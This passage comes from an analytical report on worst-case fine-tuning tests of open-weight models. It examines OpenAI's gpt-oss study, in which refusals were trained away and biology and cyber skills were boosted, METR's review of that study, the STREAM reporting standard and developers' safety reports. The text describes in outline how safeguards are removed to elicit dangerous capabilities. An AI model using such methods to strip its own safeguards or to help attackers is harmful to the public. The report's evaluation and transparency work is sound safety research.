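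A report needs both the final run and the total because an attacker who copies a published recipe pays for only one run, while one who has to find the recipe also pays for the search. At $50 a run, a search of 40 trials like TamperBench's would cost $2,000. That is still much less than good data costs, and far less than the well-funded adversary that Wallace and colleagues assumed for gpt-oss could spend.

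## OpenAI's gpt-oss fine-tuning study and METR's review of it

OpenAI tried to act as that well-funded adversary in 2025, before it released the weights of its language model gpt-oss-120b in August. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They compared the resulting model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open-weight models from other developers. They concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open-weight models but would not significantly advance them.

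Unlike the researchers who re-tested TAR, OpenAI was attacking its own model and stood to gain from a low score. It invited outside reviewers to comment on the method, and one of them, the nonprofit evaluator METR, later published its own account.

### The attack and its results

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, rates a model's capability in biology as High if the model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues used malicious fine-tuning to test whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss-120b to that level. They assumed that the attacker had machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

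The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. To make the biology model, they also trained it on biology questions and on searching the web, because browsing had raised earlier models' scores on biology tests. To make the cybersecurity model, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text.

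The biology model scored one point higher than o3 on a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower than o3 on the other three in-house tests. On written questions about creating a biological threat, it beat the expert score of about 20%. The released model scored about zero on these questions because it refused to answer. The biology model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had added training data for that skill. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio helped run four more tests. On average, the biology model did about as well on them as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

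Training slightly raised the score on professional-level cybersecurity challenges, but within the margin of error. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI puts the fine-tuned model 3 points below o3 on these challenges. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals. Neither helped much in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tests, and the fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early.

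OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level, so a model that scored lower than o3 on the same tests should be below High too. This inference is fairly safe for cybersecurity, where OpenAI considered o3 well below High. The margin was smaller in biology, and METR (2025) points out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which asks models to find and fix errors in published laboratory protocols. The biology conclusion therefore depended heavily on that kind of task.

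### Comparing a fine-tuned model with untrained rivals

Wallace and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned model with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to assess how much the release would add to what attackers could already download. They did not fine-tune these models. They say they lacked the capacity to do so for every model, and acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the other models' worst-case capabilities.

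OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, which made its conclusion harder to reach. Fine-tuning them could only have raised their worst-case scores, which would have made gpt-oss look like a smaller addition. If a rival without fine-tuning matches the fine-tuned gpt-oss on a test, readers can be reasonably confident that the rival is at least as capable on that test. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the three rivals by a statistically significant margin on one test, TroubleshootingBench. It is unknown how much of that lead would remain if the rivals were fine-tuned too, but fine-tuning alone can't explain it, because the original gpt-oss was also significantly ahead.

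A comparison like this can also make a series of releases look harmless. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, the small increases may still add up to a dangerous level of capability. Wallace and colleagues make this point themselves and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

### What the paper discloses

The paper is considerably more informative about the cybersecurity model than about the biology model:

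| | Biology model | Cybersecurity model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | A near-final version of gpt-oss-120b | The same |
| Training data | Sources named, but no sizes or proportions | 264 challenges, with a breakdown by category |
| Hyperparameters | No values | No values |
| Data for choosing a checkpoint | None named | Cybench, a public set of challenges |
| Final tests | Four in-house tests and four with SecureBio | Professional challenges and five simulated networks |
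| Repeated training runs | None reported | None reported |
| Compute spent | Not stated | Not stated |

The biology data came from several public question sets, including WMDP, and from internal sets on subjects such as organic chemistry. The researchers also used the browsing tasks behind Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. They had o3 insert mistakes into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

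Readers can look up the public sets, but not the number of altered protocols. That number matters most because the fine-tuned model fell short of experts on the skill those protocols were meant to teach. If it trained on 200 of them, a larger set might well have helped, whereas a shortfall after 50,000 would be much better evidence that the model was near its limit. The training also covered only the kinds of mistake that o3 produced, which may differ from the ones that spoil real experiments.

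The paper describes no check for overlap between the biology training data and the tests, although the company Gryphon Scientific helped create one of the training sets and two of the tests. Overlap would have raised the scores, so it can't explain why the model fell short of the experts. The researchers took more care in cybersecurity, where they removed challenges from Cybench that also appeared in their other sets and blocked websites that contained solutions. They saw no cheating through the browser.

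The 264 cybersecurity challenges are a small collection for an attacker with a seven-figure budget. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data was relatively small and incomplete. It covered cryptography well but had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, which would be valuable to an attacker.

### Settings and the choice of checkpoint

The paper's only comment on its hyperparameter search is that removing refusals without harming other abilities took "mild hyperparameter tuning". It gives no learning rate, batch size or number of steps for any of the models, and no range of values tried. In the model card, OpenAI adds that the team consulted colleagues about which settings would maximize performance and changed the settings when necessary. So the team made some effort to find good settings, but readers can't tell how many configurations it tried.

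For the cybersecurity model, the researchers trained on the high-school, collegiate and uncategorised challenges, used Cybench to decide when to stop, and kept the professional challenges for the final test. The choice of checkpoint therefore didn't inflate the professional score.

Wallace and colleagues name no equivalent of Cybench for the biology model. They plot the model's score on the biological-threat questions over the course of training, so they were tracking at least one of the final tests, but they don't explain how they decided when to stop. If they picked the checkpoint with the best test scores, those scores are slightly too high, which is the safer direction of error for this purpose. If they stopped after a fixed number of steps, the model might still have been improving.

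### Confidence intervals and training variation

The paper reports confidence intervals for its scores but no repeated training runs. For the cybersecurity tests, the researchers computed the intervals by resampling the attempts of a model they had already trained. These intervals don't account for differences between separate training runs, which were large in the BERT and TAR experiments. Results may vary less with reinforcement learning on a model as large as gpt-oss-120b, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell without a second run.

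The 3-point gap to o3 on professional challenges is small enough that a second run could have changed it. But matching o3 would not have changed OpenAI's cybersecurity verdict, because the company considered o3 well below High. Repeated runs would have been more useful in biology, where o3 was closer to High.

The cybersecurity intervals are also labeled inconsistently. The figure caption calls them 95% confidence intervals, but according to a footnote they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the resampled scores, which is a 90% interval. If the errors are roughly normal, true 95% intervals would be about 19% wider. Wider intervals would not weaken the finding that training brought no clear improvement, but they would make the ranking of gpt-oss below o3 less certain.

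The same footnote warns that the intervals can be skewed. The cybersecurity score is pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, and OpenAI estimated it from 16 attempts per challenge. Suppose a model solves a challenge once in 16 attempts. A random choice of 12 different attempts includes the successful one three times in four, so the usual estimate of pass@12 is 0.75. If the researchers resample with replacement, the same failed attempt can come up repeatedly, and the average falls to:

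$$1-\left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^{12}\approx 0.54$$

The intervals are therefore too low for challenges the model rarely solves. Tang and colleagues found the same bias in the formula for the expected best run. The simplest fix would be to publish the number of successes for each challenge.

The biology tests are small as well. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI created for this study, covers errors in 52 unpublished protocols, and the main comparison uses one question per protocol. With 52 questions, a score near 36% has a sampling standard error of about 7 percentage points. The expert threshold of 36.4% is also uncertain because it is the 80th percentile of only 12 experts' scores, which puts it close to the third-best score.

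### The budget on paper and the budget in practice

Wallace and colleagues describe an attacker with a budget on the order of $1 million but don't state what OpenAI spent. At the $4 per GPU-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assumed, $1 million buys 250,000 GPU-hours. If OpenAI spent $50,000, it tested an attacker with at most a twentieth of the resources it described, whereas spending several million would have made the test at least as demanding as described. The OpenAI model card mentions cost estimates as something for later follow-up.

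OpenAI's training software was probably better than what most attackers had in 2025, which makes the test stricter in one respect. Outsiders can check the result by fine-tuning the public weights, but they can't examine OpenAI's fine-tuned versions because the company kept them private.

### Other methods the researchers tried

Wallace and colleagues also tried several other methods on the cybersecurity tasks. They trained gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions from a precursor of o3, both as written and after gpt-oss had reworded them to resemble its own style. In another method, gpt-oss proposed several next actions at each step and picked the best. The researchers write that none of the alternatives added more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

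That claim is hard to reconcile with the model card, since a four-point gain would more than close a three-point gap. The results in the two documents come from slightly different versions of gpt-oss, and the gains may refer to a different measure, such as success on the first attempt. A table of scores for each method would have settled this.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that imitating a weaker model's answers can hold down a model's score. Demonstrations from a precursor of o3 were therefore a poor way to test whether gpt-oss could surpass o3. Keeping only the successful solutions was reasonable, but it removed the hardest challenges from the training data.

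Simply retrying is another option for an attacker. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts:

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

Here *p* is the success rate of a single attempt, and *α* reflects how far repeated attempts fail for the same reasons. Attempts are independent when *α* is 1, and each extra attempt helps less when *α* is lower. Using what they call a naive method, they estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. By the same formula, it would need at most half as many, about 184, to reach 50% if *α* is at most 1. They consider hundreds of attempts feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code in private, but think that needing so many would deter someone trying to remain unnoticed on a live system.

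In biology, OpenAI had the model answer each multiple-choice question many times and took the most common answer, but this brought no further improvement. OpenAI didn't restore the hazardous documents it had filtered out of the original training data, and it notes that restoring them might have raised the score further.

The researchers say they left out details to avoid instructing attackers, and judged that a high-level description was safe enough to publish. That is a good reason to withhold the altered protocols or a working configuration, but a weaker one for leaving out the number of training runs or the total spent.

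### What METR saw

OpenAI invited METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before the release. METR published its account in October 2025. METR had assessed whether the methodology could show that an attacker might fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to High capability, but not whether OpenAI should release the weights.

OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of test runs. The preliminary results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model given the same kind of fine-tuning. The reviewers also questioned the researchers in a session that OpenAI says lasted an hour. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b and told METR which recommendations it had adopted.

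Because the review came first, the reviewers could still change the experiment. But in its account, METR mentions no transcripts or unpublished results from gpt-oss itself. It relied on the published paper and OpenAI's explanations to judge the final experiments. The review therefore provides third-party attestation of the method and the data, but much weaker attestation of the runs behind the published scores.

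The review did show some things that the paper does not. People outside OpenAI had examined the composition of the training data and raised specific objections to it. One of METR's urgent recommendations was to train on biology data more like ProtocolQA, which suggests that the original plan was weak on the test that separated o3 from the expert baselines. OpenAI responded by adding the altered protocols. Wallace and colleagues attribute that dataset to their own initial experiments, which may also be true, but the paper does not mention that a reviewer had asked for it.

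OpenAI accepted METR's recommendations only if it could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, which would have ruled out, for example, spending three months collecting expert demonstrations. METR had also signed a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR writes that the approval process did not change its conclusions, but that it made one material edit. In a passage about OpenAI's thresholds, it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, because OpenAI considers the content of drafts confidential.

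### Seventeen recommendations

METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. Besides the training data, the urgent ones asked OpenAI to:

- run further checks on ProtocolQA, an earlier version of which had overestimated performance
- show how scores changed when the model used more computation while answering
- clarify what compute, expertise and data the assumed attacker had
- separate failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability
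- give clear criteria for classifying a model as High.

METR considers the first five urgent recommendations, including the one on training data, to be implemented and the last only partially addressed. Its table lists 17 recommendations in total, of which eight are marked as implemented, including five of the seven on elicitation but only two of the six on additional tests.

METR also writes that OpenAI's model card gives the number as nine. The difference is probably the recommendation on criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented. The card's summary combines the recommendations from all reviewers. It reports 22, of which OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had labelled urgent. These totals are hard to reconcile with METR's. If 17 of the 22 came from METR and six of those were urgent, the other reviewers made only five, so at most 11 could have been urgent, one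 fewer than the card reports. The two organisations must have counted or labelled some recommendations differently, and a published list naming the reviewer for each item would have removed the doubt.

The card does explain three urgent recommendations that OpenAI rejected, though none of them is on METR's urgent list. One was to let the model generate several answers and pick the best in every evaluation. OpenAI expected little gain from this because it had tried similar methods elsewhere. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it reflects real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI replied that removing it would leave a major gap. The third concerned a comparison of refusals in open and closed models.

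Neither OpenAI nor METR mentions a recommendation to repeat the training with new seeds or to publish the total compute. METR lists only its six urgent recommendations in full, so it may have raised these points among the others.

### A threshold that only OpenAI knows

The unresolved recommendation affects how readers should interpret every biology score in the study. OpenAI publishes expert baselines for individual tests but does not say which of them a model must exceed to count as High. When METR asked, OpenAI first replied that it decides this through a holistic process. METR raised the point again after the paper appeared, and OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capability. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

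Outside readers can locate OpenAI's threshold for High capability only roughly. It lies above o3, which OpenAI judged to be below High, and no higher than ChatGPT Agent, a later model that the company treated as High in biology. If a second training run had raised gpt-oss above the expert baseline on ProtocolQA but not on TroubleshootingBench, readers could not have worked out whether that model was High.

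Pre-registration stops a developer from changing its thresholds after seeing the scores, but it protects readers only if someone else can check the record. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them fixed across releases. As a compromise, it suggests sharing any updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation. Neither option would reveal how to fine-tune a model.

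Wallace and colleagues changed the last sentence of the abstract when they presented the study at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They had originally written that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. In the new version, they wrote that the results led them to believe that the net new harm from the release was limited. This is a stronger claim about the world, but the rest of the abstract, including the comparisons, barely changed.

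### Open-weight releases since gpt-oss

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify text according to a policy the user supplies. OpenAI made them by fine-tuning the gpt-oss models without adding any biology or cybersecurity data, and therefore decided that its earlier worst-case study also applied to them. That is plausible for a small change of purpose, but any weakness in the earlier study also affects the assessment of the new models.

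Comparable studies by other developers appear to be rare. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model known to its authors whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats such tests as necessary for assessing the worst case, but notes that it is still unclear how to estimate that case rigorously.

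At least one developer of open-weight models, the Chinese company Z.AI, now endorses worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, calls this evaluation a necessary step for an open-weight release. The framework also recommends testing other ways of altering a model, such as merging it with another model or editing its weights directly, which OpenAI's study did not cover. It recommends that developers re-test the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data or methods, instead of relying on an earlier assessment.

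The framework cites Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of a cautious release. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first. Z.AI then widened access and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues describe the order of these steps but give no fine-tuning procedure or scores, so readers can learn little from the example about how hard anyone tried to make GLM-5.3 dangerous.

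Two large American releases followed late in 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters that uses 42 billion at a time. Amazon (2026) released Ergo in December and advertised that customers can adapt it with their own data. Its announcement concentrates on coding, office work, speed and cost. Launch posts are not a reliable record of safety testing, so these announcements are not evidence that either company skipped it.

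Tse and colleagues expect direct misuse to be limited mainly to well-resourced groups, because models of this size are expensive to run and fine-tune. But one such group can publish its fine-tuned version for anyone to download. A developer that bases its test on a typical user's budget would therefore underestimate what that user may eventually obtain.

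## The STREAM standard and what developers' model reports say about fine-tuning

A developer that fine-tunes a model for a safety test would normally describe the work in its model report, but in mid-2025 developers had no widely used standard for what to include. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed one that August in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. STREAM stands for "a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Version 1 covers benchmarks of chemical and biological ability, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score.

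The eight authors include researchers from METR, SecureBio, Stanford University and GovAI, which studies AI governance. The three lead authors each expanded an earlier checklist by a member of the team, then merged their drafts. They collected comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also used a near-final version to score two recent model reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response.

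### Six groups of criteria

STREAM has 28 criteria:

| Group | Criteria | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger that the test concerns, the scores that would indicate it, and a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number and format of questions, source of the answer key, and how people or models graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, and methods for bringing out the model's abilities |
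| Performance | 3 | Scores, uncertainty, number of test runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baselines | 5 | Human scores, or the reason for having none and another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, the results that would have changed it, forecasts, time for review, and disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives. For example, the questions about human graders don't apply to a test that a model graded.

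Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a set of further details. A report earns half a point for meeting the whole minimum, and a full point if it also contains all or most of the further details. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion. They introduced the half point to recognise developers who make an honest but incomplete effort.

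The score measures reporting, not the quality of the evaluation. A developer could run a poor test and still get full marks by describing it well enough for readers to see its faults. Graders count only what is in the model report, so a developer gets no credit for details in a separate paper.

### What STREAM requires for fine-tuning

The third elicitation criterion includes fine-tuning. To meet the minimum, the developer has to describe how it prompted the model and sampled its answers, and state whether the model had tools or scaffolding (software that helps a model work through a task). It should also describe fine-tuning "where applicable". For full credit, it has to describe all of these in great detail, including the fine-tuning dataset, how it designed the prompts, the sampling settings, and the limits on time or tokens.

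The words "where applicable" weaken the requirement considerably. A developer has to state whether it used tools, but it doesn't have to say so if it did no fine-tuning. If a report never mentions fine-tuning, readers can't tell whether the developer did none or left it out. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders will often be unable to detect poor compliance with conditional requirements, and that poor compliance may not affect the score.

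The "all or most" rule may also let a developer earn the full point without describing its fine-tuning dataset, if it describes its prompts, sampling settings and token limits thoroughly.

Most of what a reader needs to judge fine-tuning is not on STREAM's list at all, although the standard often requires similar information about the test:

| | Named for training | Named for testing |
|---|---|---|
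| Data | The dataset, for full credit | Number of questions, source of the answer key, and quality checks |
| Hyperparameters | Nothing | Sampling settings, such as temperature |
| Seeds | Nothing | Number of test runs and a measure of uncertainty |
| Selection procedure | Nothing | Reason for reporting the mean, the maximum or another statistic |
| Compute spent | Nothing | Limits on time or tokens |

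The requirement mentions only the dataset, though a strict grader might take "a high degree of detail" to include the training method. In justifying the criterion, McCaslin and colleagues cite an argument that the phrase "custom fine-tuning" alone is much less informative than a description of the type of data and the methods.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 2,000 expert-written answers and tests it ten times, getting an average score of 47%. The developer's report describes the answers and gives the sampling settings. If repeated tests have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.4 points either way, which looks precise. But if separate training runs have a standard deviation of 7 points, as they did on the smallest task in the BERT experiments, the interval leaves out most of the uncertainty. Readers also can't tell whether the developer trained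 the model once or picked the best of 30 attempts.

The sample answers in the standard have the same imbalance. The elicitation sample describes prompts, scientific databases, calculators and a team of six working for eight weeks, but no fine-tuning. The automated grading sample describes a grader fine-tuned on 2,847 expert-graded examples, none of which came from the test. A developer that followed these samples would disclose more about how it trained the grader than about how it trained the model being tested.

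Some other criteria could fill part of the gap. Developers have to report results under major variations in test conditions or state that they ran no such tests, and these results could include scores with and without fine-tuning. Developers also have to forecast how much the model might improve with better elicitation over the next three to six months, and also over the next 12 to 24 months if they plan to release the weights. A developer that saw scores still rising when training stopped would have good evidence for such a forecast, but it wouldn't have to publish the training curve.

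### The case for a short standard

McCaslin and colleagues meant the standard to add little work to a rigorous evaluation, because developers write model reports to tight commercial deadlines, often with contributions from several teams. They wrote their own sample answers and found that many criteria took only a few sentences to address. They also supplied a three-page template, which has a row for fine-tuning and the data used.

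STREAM is meant to avoid requests for hazardous information or proprietary methods, and some training settings might count as proprietary. Many benchmark tests also involve no fine-tuning, so a long list of training questions would be irrelevant to much of what developers report.

Experience with other documentation supports their caution. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluation Cards* that documentation that evaluators must fill in by hand has historically not been widely adopted. A longer standard would be worse than a short one if its length led developers to ignore it.

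However, brevity doesn't justify leaving out simple counts. Training logs normally contain the number of runs, the seeds and the GPU-hours, so reporting them would take a line or two. STREAM already has separate questions for human and automated graders, and developers answer only those that apply. Similar questions for fine-tuned models would add no work for a developer that did no fine-tuning. Confidentiality is a better reason to withhold a training recipe than the number of times the developer tried it.

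The authors also wanted to prevent superficial compliance, but the current wording may not do so for fine-tuned models. In the gpt-oss study, for example, OpenAI named the sources of its biology training data. That might satisfy the dataset requirement, even though readers can't tell how many examples or training runs produced the scores.

McCaslin and colleagues expect to revise the standard and say that extending it to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement would be relatively straightforward. Version 1 was still the latest in October 2025, when three of them used it to assess published reports. A cybersecurity version would need different wording for reinforcement learning, because developers would have to describe the tasks and the scoring rule instead of a dataset.

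### Attestation for sensitive details

A developer can withhold sensitive information without losing credit if it uses third-party attestation. It gives the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and confirms this in the model report. The body then provides a statement about those details. McCaslin and colleagues point out where this is most likely to be necessary, but developers may use it for any detail they reasonably believe would be harmful to publish.

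The requirements are stricter for some criteria than for others. For methods of getting around safeguards, the developer only has to share the details with at least one third party. For elicitation, if the developer can't demonstrate rigor without revealing sensitive details, the third party has to attest to it. Attestation is much more useful for fine-tuning, because a third party can receive a dataset without checking whether it was any good.

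Suppose a developer trains a model on 500 laboratory protocols that are too dangerous to publish. If the outside body checked a random sample of 50 and found serious errors in 12, readers would know that a low score may reflect bad training data. They would learn almost nothing about the protocols' quality if the body confirmed only that it had received them.

The timing of a review also limits what the reviewer can attest to. METR, for example, reviewed the gpt-oss study before OpenAI ran the final experiments. To attest to the reported score, an outside reviewer would also have to see the list of completed runs and how the developer chose among them.

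### Three model reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped write the standard. They chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so typical practice was probably worse. The developers had published these reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison shows their existing habits rather than their compliance with the standard.

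For most benchmarks, two of the three researchers independently compared the report with each criterion and wrote down their reasons. Only one did so for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because time was short. All three then discussed the judgments and settled a few persistent disagreements by majority vote. Before finalising their assessments, they sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

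OpenAI's o3 report at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. These counts include criteria that earned only half a point, so they overstate how complete the reports were.

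Reed and colleagues also recorded the best result on each criterion across all the reports. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one developer, and another eight were met only partially. No developer met the other seven even partially, including the elicitation criterion that covers fine-tuning. Reed and colleagues also highlight the lack of sample questions and of a concrete statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

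Since 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partially met, the other seven must have fallen short of even the minimum. Readers therefore had no complete list of how any of the three developers prompted, equipped or trained its model for a given test. The developers may still have mentioned fine-tuning, since a report could describe it and miss the minimum by leaving out, for example, how the developer sampled the answers.

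Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have withheld details of their elicitation because the details could help attackers or were commercially valuable. They recommend that developers publish as much as they can and give the full details to a third party, which can publicly confirm that the elicitation followed best practices.

Their case studies show how a detail of method can change the meaning of a score. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio used a harder version that requires the model to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Both models may have been too close to the easier version's ceiling for it to show a difference between them. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but SecureBio published its recommended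 method only after the o3 report came out. Fine-tuning on weak demonstrations can create a similar ceiling, so two models that score the same after poor training might differ after better training.

In the Gemini 2.5 Pro report, Google DeepMind compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. In this case the missing human baseline mattered more than any missing elicitation detail, because better elicitation could only have strengthened the conclusion that the model performed at expert level.

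The comparison covers three reports from a few months of 2025, and the researchers acknowledge that others might score some items differently. Their overall impression was that model reports had become more detailed over time.

### Safeguards and model variants in 2026

In 2026, developers and outside testers have been fairly specific about which safeguards were active during a test. This matters for fine-tuning because evaluators who receive a model version that doesn't refuse may not need to train away refusals themselves.

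SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), all of them used the same checkpoint but had different safeguards. One was an unreleased "railfree" version with no biological safeguards in the model or the surrounding system. In another, only the system-level classifiers, which detect dangerous biology content, were switched off.

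An early version with the classifiers off rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards always refused the task. Without clear labels for each version, these results would seem to contradict one another.

A model without safeguards may not show everything the original can do. McCaslin and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o1 scored higher with mitigations than without them on two chemical and biological tests, and they suggest that the training used to make a "helpful-only" model may reduce its ability. Before treating the score of a model without safeguards as a worst case, readers would need to know how the developer removed the refusals and whether the model got worse on harmless tasks. A large loss of ability is less likely if both models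 come from the same checkpoint, but that doesn't rule out further training.

SecureBio received access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. In those 18 days it found a serious weakness in the safeguards, but it would have had little time to collect expert demonstrations and train a model on them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the tests used to assess High biological capability, the tests used to assess Critical capability, and additional tests that are only informative. This helps readers judge how much each test counts towards the safety assessment, which is the subject of one of STREAM's threat-relevance criteria. OpenAI also describes how it built some of the new tests. It says that a test of predicting experimental outcomes uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics (quoted in Turner, *Biosecurity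 Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026).

AISI tested the same model's hacking ability on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which has no planted route for an attacker. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models solved the network. More elicitation could not have reversed that finding. The paper warns that the cyber safeguards were disabled, so the results don't reflect the models' performance in public use.

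Anthropic's system card describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 has additional safeguards for high-risk subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic reports that the later 5.1 versions matched or exceeded Mythos 5's cybersecurity performance across the company's internal tests.

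According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 therefore focused on whether the model could replace or meaningfully speed up expert researchers. Elicitation details matter little once a developer assumes the danger exists, but they matter a great deal when it claims that a model is still below the higher threshold. Good training data for that threshold would also be harder to get, because few people could write the demonstrations.

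Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page directs readers to safety reports for full evaluation results and to model cards for summaries. Under STREAM's single-document rule, a grader who looked only at the model card would give no credit for details in the safety report. The cybersecurity section of the company's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* considers how far the model could cut the cost of major attacks if someone built it into a larger AI system. This focus makes sense for a closed model, because an attacker without the weights can still add tools and software around it.

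When developers state that safeguards were off, they describe only part of their elicitation. Readers still don't know whether anyone trained the model to perform better on the test, which is a separate step from removing refusals.

### Open-weight models

Training by outsiders is a more immediate concern for open-weight models, and in 2025 some of their developers published far less about dangerous capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compared seven companies that July, listed no biological or chemical evaluations for the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. It listed more than ten for Claude Opus 4 and rated the level of detail in their reporting as high. That rating is compatible with Anthropic's modest STREAM scores, since a report can be much more detailed than competitors' reports and still omit information that readers need.

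STREAM lets developers of less advanced models avoid the expense of testing human experts if they show that a more capable frontier model scores higher on the same test. Like Wallace and colleagues, McCaslin and colleagues warn that a series of such comparisons can hide a dangerous level of ability.

A model report's comparison between a frontier model and a less advanced one can also mislead when the frontier model is closed and the other has open weights. Suppose the open model scores 40% as released and the closed one scores 50%. Anyone can fine-tune the open model, and that might raise its score to 55%. A fair comparison would use the open model's score after serious fine-tuning, as OpenAI did when it compared gpt-oss with o3.

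### Missing settings across the field

STREAM covers one subject and a few detailed reports. Reuel and colleagues looked at evaluation reporting much more broadly, with a system that combines results from leaderboards, evaluation software and other public sources. According to their abstract, the collection has 101,843 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

They first checked for the minimum settings needed to repeat a test. For ordinary benchmarks, these were the temperature and the maximum answer length. Tests of AI agents also needed a description of the software around the model, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Temperature was missing for 93.9%, and every agent test lacked the plan and the limits.

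Developers' own results had the largest gaps. For 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark, the collection contained results from both the developer and an outside party. The outside parties' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none. Part of this difference may come from how the results were collected, since a setting published in a long PDF might never reach a leaderboard or a shared database. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to the public record itself and argue that any platform using the same sources would have them.

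The minimal set doesn't include seeds or hardware, so a result that passes the check may still not be exactly repeatable. The figures cover only test settings, so they can't show how often developers disclose training settings. But temperature is usually missing, even though it is a single number that evaluators choose before a test, so developers probably didn't routinely volunteer a much longer list of training settings that no standard called for.

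The benchmarks were also sparsely documented. Reuel and colleagues checked them against a list of 28 fields, including the test's purpose, scoring rules and known limitations. The median benchmark had 10.7% of this information, or about three fields. None had a link to a preregistration, a plan published before the evaluation.

Unlike STREAM, the system has no grades or pass mark. It shows readers what is missing and lets them decide whether the omission matters. This approach is easier to apply to thousands of models, but it puts less pressure on each developer to fill the gaps.

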